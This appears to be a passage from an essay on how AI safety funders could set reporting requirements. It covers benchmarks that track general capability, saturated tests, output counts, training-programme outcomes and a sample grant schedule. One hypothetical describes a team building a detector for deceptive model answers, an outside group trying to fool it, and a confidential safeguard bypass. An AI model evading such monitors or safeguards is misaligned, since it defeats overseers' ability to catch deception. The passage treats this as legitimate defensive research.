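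Others are working on training and software. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (July 2026), by the developer of a course on the fundamentals of AI safety grantmaking, discusses questions that grantmakers ask about applicants, such as how competent they are and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects, discussed with Habryka his plans for a better version of the S-Process. More staff and better software could make it easier to explain decisions to applicants, but a funder could have both without publishing the criteria Green-Lowe asked for.

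## How could reporting requirements be set for AI safety work?

A funder that wants more than a light check-in but less than a points system like Green-Lowe's has to decide which numbers to trust. AI safety researchers score AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and publish papers and code that a funder can count. Training programmes can find out where their graduates work. All of these indicators can mislead, and AI itself has made some of them less reliable.

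### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Suppose a team promises to make a model more truthful and offers a benchmark score as its milestone. The score could rise because the team's method works, or because the team switched to a more capable model halfway through.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many safety benchmarks have this weakness. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that the models differed as much as possible. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means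 more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What a high score should show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
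| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The capability score explained about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 ability tests, so a typical test would have a correlation of roughly 0.84 with it, the square root of 0.71. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore behave much like ordinary ability tests.

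A metric's formula can make it track something other than the property it is meant to measure. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it assigns 70 percent confidence to its answers. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the assigned probability and what happened, where lower is better. Suppose one model always assigns 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time, while another always assigns 90 percent and is right 80 percent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, yet the second has the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.24, because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

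A high correlation suggests that a safety property will improve anyway as models become more capable. The property may still be important, but Ren and colleagues think safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A comparison between models can't show whether a particular method works, but a team can test the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last, because researchers have dropped similar ones before. A funder can do more than a research community to enforce the rule, by writing it into the grant agreement.

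*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* names grant applications as one cause of safetywashing, which means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Researchers have a reason to describe ordinary capability work as safety work if that appeals to grantmakers. The paper has no data on how often this happens, but its main recommendation, to report how new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, is easy enough to follow anyway.

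Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. This may be because the benchmarks define a word such as "bias" in different but valid ways, but a promise to reduce bias still means little until the team names the test. One version of BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. This version is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

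*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Among seven models, those that did better on one safety benchmark tended to do worse on another (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A small team that can afford to test only a few models could therefore honestly report a trade-off that doesn't exist.

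Few benchmark developers guard against such errors. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68 percent of the safety benchmarks it covers test a single exchange with a model, although people often use models over many steps.

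### Scores that expire or depend on the set-up

A benchmark can also become useless before a grant ends. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures mathematical ability, not safety, but it shows how fast this can happen. When Epoch announced the set in July 2025, the best score was 6.25 percent (Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98 percent for its newest model and described the tier as saturated (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). A two-year grant that began when the set was announced would have had ten months left.

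The test changed in the meantime. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two problems that had affected earlier scores, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It now labels that version of the set "old". A team that had promised a certain percentage would have had to renegotiate what the percentage meant.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models score close to the highest anyone expects. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks studied were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Benchmarks put together by experts lasted longer. Keeping the test questions secret seemed to make no difference, but only four of the 60 had secret questions, which is too few to rule out a benefit.

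If a benchmark is valid, saturation may mean that developers have solved the problem it tests. But a funder that pays for a new benchmark should ask who will replace the questions once models can answer them, and should budget for that work. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), writing questions that are still hard requires people who work close to the limit of human ability in the subject.

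Scores also depend on the test set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model under two set-ups, published on the same day. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and its best score was 62.7 percent. The other set-up preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and the best score was 99.9 percent. At low reasoning effort, the gap between the set-ups was far wider, with scores of 17.5 and 98.0 percent.

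The standard set-up allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and the other set-up shows what this model can do with the features its developer built for it. But the model would miss a milestone of "80 percent on ARC-AGI-3" in one set-up and easily pass it in the other. A grant agreement that uses a score should therefore specify the model, the set-up, the amount of computing and the version of the test.

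### Counting code and papers

Anyone can check output counts, but AI tools have made many outputs much easier to produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. The tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by up to 180 percent, but projects rose by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

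Suppose a team used to make 100 commits for each release. With the full effect of these tools, it would make about 215 per release. A funder that judged productivity by commits would think the team had become almost three times as productive, although it had released only 30 percent more. Even releases may overstate the gain, because Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps in four online marketplaces but no increase in total use. They attribute the gap to the parts of the work that people still have to do.

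The matching can't remove every difference between developers who adopt AI tools and those who don't, and the study didn't look at research papers. AI tools can draft papers too, so paper counts have probably become a less useful measure, but the size of that effect is unknown. For software, a funder would learn more by asking which outside groups use the software and what they have found with it.

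### Where trainees end up

Training programmes have more concrete results to report, because people's jobs are often public. MATS, one of the largest, pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. In its *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 78 percent of the 72 alumni who answered a 2024 survey were working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Of those asked about their publications, 78 percent said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But only 46 percent of alumni replied, and the 30 percent of alumni who said they would have taken part without a stipend might well have been committed enough to enter the field anyway.

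A later analysis of a 2025 survey by MATS describes its figures as an upper bound, since alumni chose whether to reply. In one of the earlier groups, 83 percent of respondents had published something since the programme, compared with 33 percent in the latest group. This fall doesn't show that the programme has got worse, because the groups are small and recent graduates have had less time to publish.

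*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by the professional evaluator Laura Thomas-Walters, examines what 17 of these programmes publish about their results. None had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The programmes already score their applicants, and an evaluator could look up who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later.

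Single programmes are too small for this to work well. Suppose 21 of the 30 people just above the line were in the field after eighteen months, and 15 of the 30 just below. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 24, so chance could explain it. If ten programmes pooled their data and found the same shares, the margin would shrink to about eight points. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data, and also getting applicants' consent or another legal basis for using it.

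Someone who works at ML4Good, which runs short courses, objected that a course exists mainly for its three best participants, who are far above the admissions cutoff. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to find a way into the field on their own. That is plausible, but the near-miss comparison can't test it, nor can it show whether an employer would have filled the job with somebody equally good. To find that out, she suggests asking the hiring manager what would have happened if the graduate hadn't applied.

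AI Safety Camp, one of the programmes with the least money, was the only one to commission and publish a full outside assessment. Ryan Kidd of MATS thought it did so because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. If he is right, some of the field's largest programmes lack a comparison group partly because funders never insisted on one. Funders have reason to ask these programmes for more measurement, since the outcome is fairly easy to observe and each programme runs repeatedly.

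### Five kinds of work

The table lists what a funder could ask of each kind of work and whether each idea comes from a source or is an inference.

| Work | What can be counted | What needs expert judgement | How the count could mislead | Proposed or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building evaluations and tools | Outside groups that use the tool; errors found and fixed; correlation with capability | Whether the test captures a real danger | The test saturates, or mostly tracks capability | Ren and colleagues propose reporting the correlation; counting users is inferred from Demirer and colleagues |
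| Empirical alignment research | Change in one fixed model with and without the method; successful replications | Whether the result will hold for more capable models | A newer model raises the score | Inferred from the benchmark studies |
| Theoretical research | Proofs that software has checked | Whether the theorem matters for real systems | Easy theorems count as much as deep ones | Inferred, partly from Australia's payments for papers |
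| Training programmes | Careers of participants and near-misses after 18 months | Quality of graduates' work; whether employers had equally good candidates | Programmes pick people who would have entered the field anyway | Thomas-Walters proposes the comparison |
| Policy advocacy | Edits that appear in bills; endorsements that officials quote | Whether the group adapts well and whom it influences | Many small edits can look better than one important one | Green-Lowe proposed the counts; the rest is inferred from work on judging advocates |

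Theoretical research has one unusually reliable indicator, the computer-checked proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an online atlas, maintained by Mario Brčić, of proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A funder can therefore be confident that a proof is correct without understanding it, but still needs a mathematician to explain whether its assumptions resemble any real AI system. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), funders should often back research that seems unlikely to work but would matter a great deal if it did. A yearly quota of theorems would discourage such research, because a team under pressure to deliver proofs would choose problems it already knew how to solve.

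An advocacy group can go a year without an accepted edit for reasons it doesn't control, so funders can consider the number of accepted edits when judging the group but shouldn't make continued funding depend on it.

### What reporting costs a small team

Suppose a two-year grant funds three researchers who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 10,800 hours in total. If the funder asks for eight quarterly reports and each takes the team 30 hours, reporting takes 240 hours, or 2.2 percent of the total. Two yearly reviews of 24 hours each would take 48 hours, or 0.4 percent. The difference is 192 hours, about five weeks of one person's time.

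That saving is welcome but small, and the team could lose more through a change in what it works on. In the earlier training team example, the weakest reward for counted work lowered the value of the work by about 3 percent, and the next stronger reward lowered it by nearly 11 percent. Here, those losses would equal more than 300 hours and more than 1,100 hours. The percentages come from an invented formula, so they show only how the loss from changed work can compare with the time spent on reporting. A funder that halves its form but still ties renewal to a benchmark score may have dealt with only the smaller problem.

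### A reporting schedule for the grant

Suppose the three researchers want to build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags deceptive answers. They plan to make it work on one small model by month 6, test it on a larger model by month 12, and invite an outside group to try to fool it by month 20. The following schedule is inferred from evidence on other fields, and nobody has tested it on AI safety grants.

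| When | What the team does | What the funder does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Writes two pages on the question, the milestones and what result would make it drop the approach | Records its own forecast, appoints two outside reviewers and states the grounds for ending the grant |
| Any time | Sends half a page when it changes a milestone; reports a dangerous finding at once | Objects within two weeks only if the new work is unsafe or outside the grant's purpose |
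| Month 12 | Spends 24 hours on the first review: 12 writing, six preparing code and data, six in discussion | Gives the reviewers' written advice; keeps paying unless a stated ground applies |
| Month 22 | Spends 24 hours on the second review, which covers failures as well as successes | Decides on renewal; if the answer is no, pays three more months of salary |

Funders could let teams revise their milestones. For example, a team might find in month 7 that its deception detector is reacting to unusual wording instead. Its milestone of testing the detector on a larger model would then be a waste of time, so the team would replace it with a study of what the detector has learned and explain the change in half a page. The team wouldn't need permission, whereas at ARPA-E the programme director decides. The funder would keep the old and new milestones side by side so that reviewers could see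 whether the team changed course because of what it learned or because it was falling behind.

A funder could count a failed method as a completed milestone if the write-up would let another group avoid the same mistake. The team would publish the write-up within three months, with the code and the number of models it tested. This would give the team a reason to finish the unexciting work of finding out why the method failed. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the attempt was competent, since otherwise a careless experiment would earn the same credit.

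**Confidential findings.** While trying to fool its detector, the team might discover a way around the safeguards of a model that millions of people use. Publishing the finding could do harm, but the team will look idle if it can't mention its best result. Under this schedule, the team tells the developer first. One reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement and checks the finding, and the team reports only that a confidential result exists and that a reviewer has confirmed it. The team and the funder also set a date, perhaps 90 days later, to reconsider publication, because otherwise a team could hide weak work indefinitely by calling it confidential.

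The funder can end the grant at month 12 if both reviewers, writing separately, conclude that the question is no longer worth answering or that this team can't answer it, and if neither supports the team's proposed replacement. The funder can also end it at any time if the team misuses the money or conceals a dangerous finding, but not over a missed milestone or a failed method. This rule is based mainly on Manso's finding that penalising early failure encourages low-risk choices. The three months of salary after a grant ends follow the example of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which provides two years.

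### Objections to the schedule

An idle or incompetent team could waste a year before anyone noticed. If quarterly reports let the funder spot such a team at month 3 instead of month 12, the funder would save nine months' funding, or 37.5 percent of the grant. For a team that works well, quarterly reporting uses an extra 1.8 percent of the grant on paperwork and loses perhaps 3 percent to distorted effort. On those figures, quarterly reports are worth having if the chance of a bad team is above about 11 percent. A funder might reasonably put the chance that high for three strangers, but not for people it has supported for years. Asking strangers to demonstrate what they have built in an hour's call in month 3 is a less burdensome precaution.

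A year is also a long time in AI. If OpenAI's figure is right, FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in 14 months. A team might spend most of a year on a weakness that the next generation of models no longer has. The team is likely to notice this before the funder does, and the schedule lets it change its plans at once. But researchers who have built careers on a question are slow to conclude that it has become pointless. For evaluations and tools, which can go out of date fastest, a short review every six months may be better.

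A more serious problem is that the schedule relies less on numbers and more on reviewers, who may share the same blind spots. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly recommending that the funder end a good project. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 4 percent of the time. If they trained with the same mentors and read the same arguments, both could be wrong up to 20 percent of the time, in which case the second opinion would add nothing. The funder could choose one reviewer from a neighbouring subject, such as computer security or statistics, or someone who has publicly doubted the approach. However, outsiders may dismiss a question merely because it is unfamiliar.

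Even good reviewers may not be able to tell which work will matter. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at assessments of 60 junior AI safety researchers. Of the two who turned out strongest, one had first been rated "somewhat above average" and the other "below average". A reviewer who can examine a year's work has more evidence than someone assessing a junior researcher, but these early ratings are still a reason to use the first review for advice and to make it hard to end a grant.

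Finally, there may not be enough independent experts. If two reviewers each spend 18 hours on a yearly review, fifty grants would take 1,800 hours, a full year's work for one researcher. The best-qualified reviewers are often competing for the same money or have worked with the team. Kidd supports the idea of an independent evaluator for AI safety but expects it to struggle to find staff, because it would need people who understand the field deeply, whom grantmakers already find hard to hire. He also warns that short-term indicators could be highly misleading, so replacing the experts with numbers would not solve the problem.

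A funder could reduce the load by sending only some grants to outside reviewers, such as a random fifth plus any that are very large or that its own staff disagree about. For fifty grants, the random fifth would take 360 hours a year. The other teams would still write the same review, knowing that an outsider might read it, but the funder's own staff would have to judge most of these reviews. For the grants that staff judge, the funder would need to replace the rule that two independent reviewers must agree before it stops paying. It could, for example, call in outside reviewers only when staff want to end a grant early.
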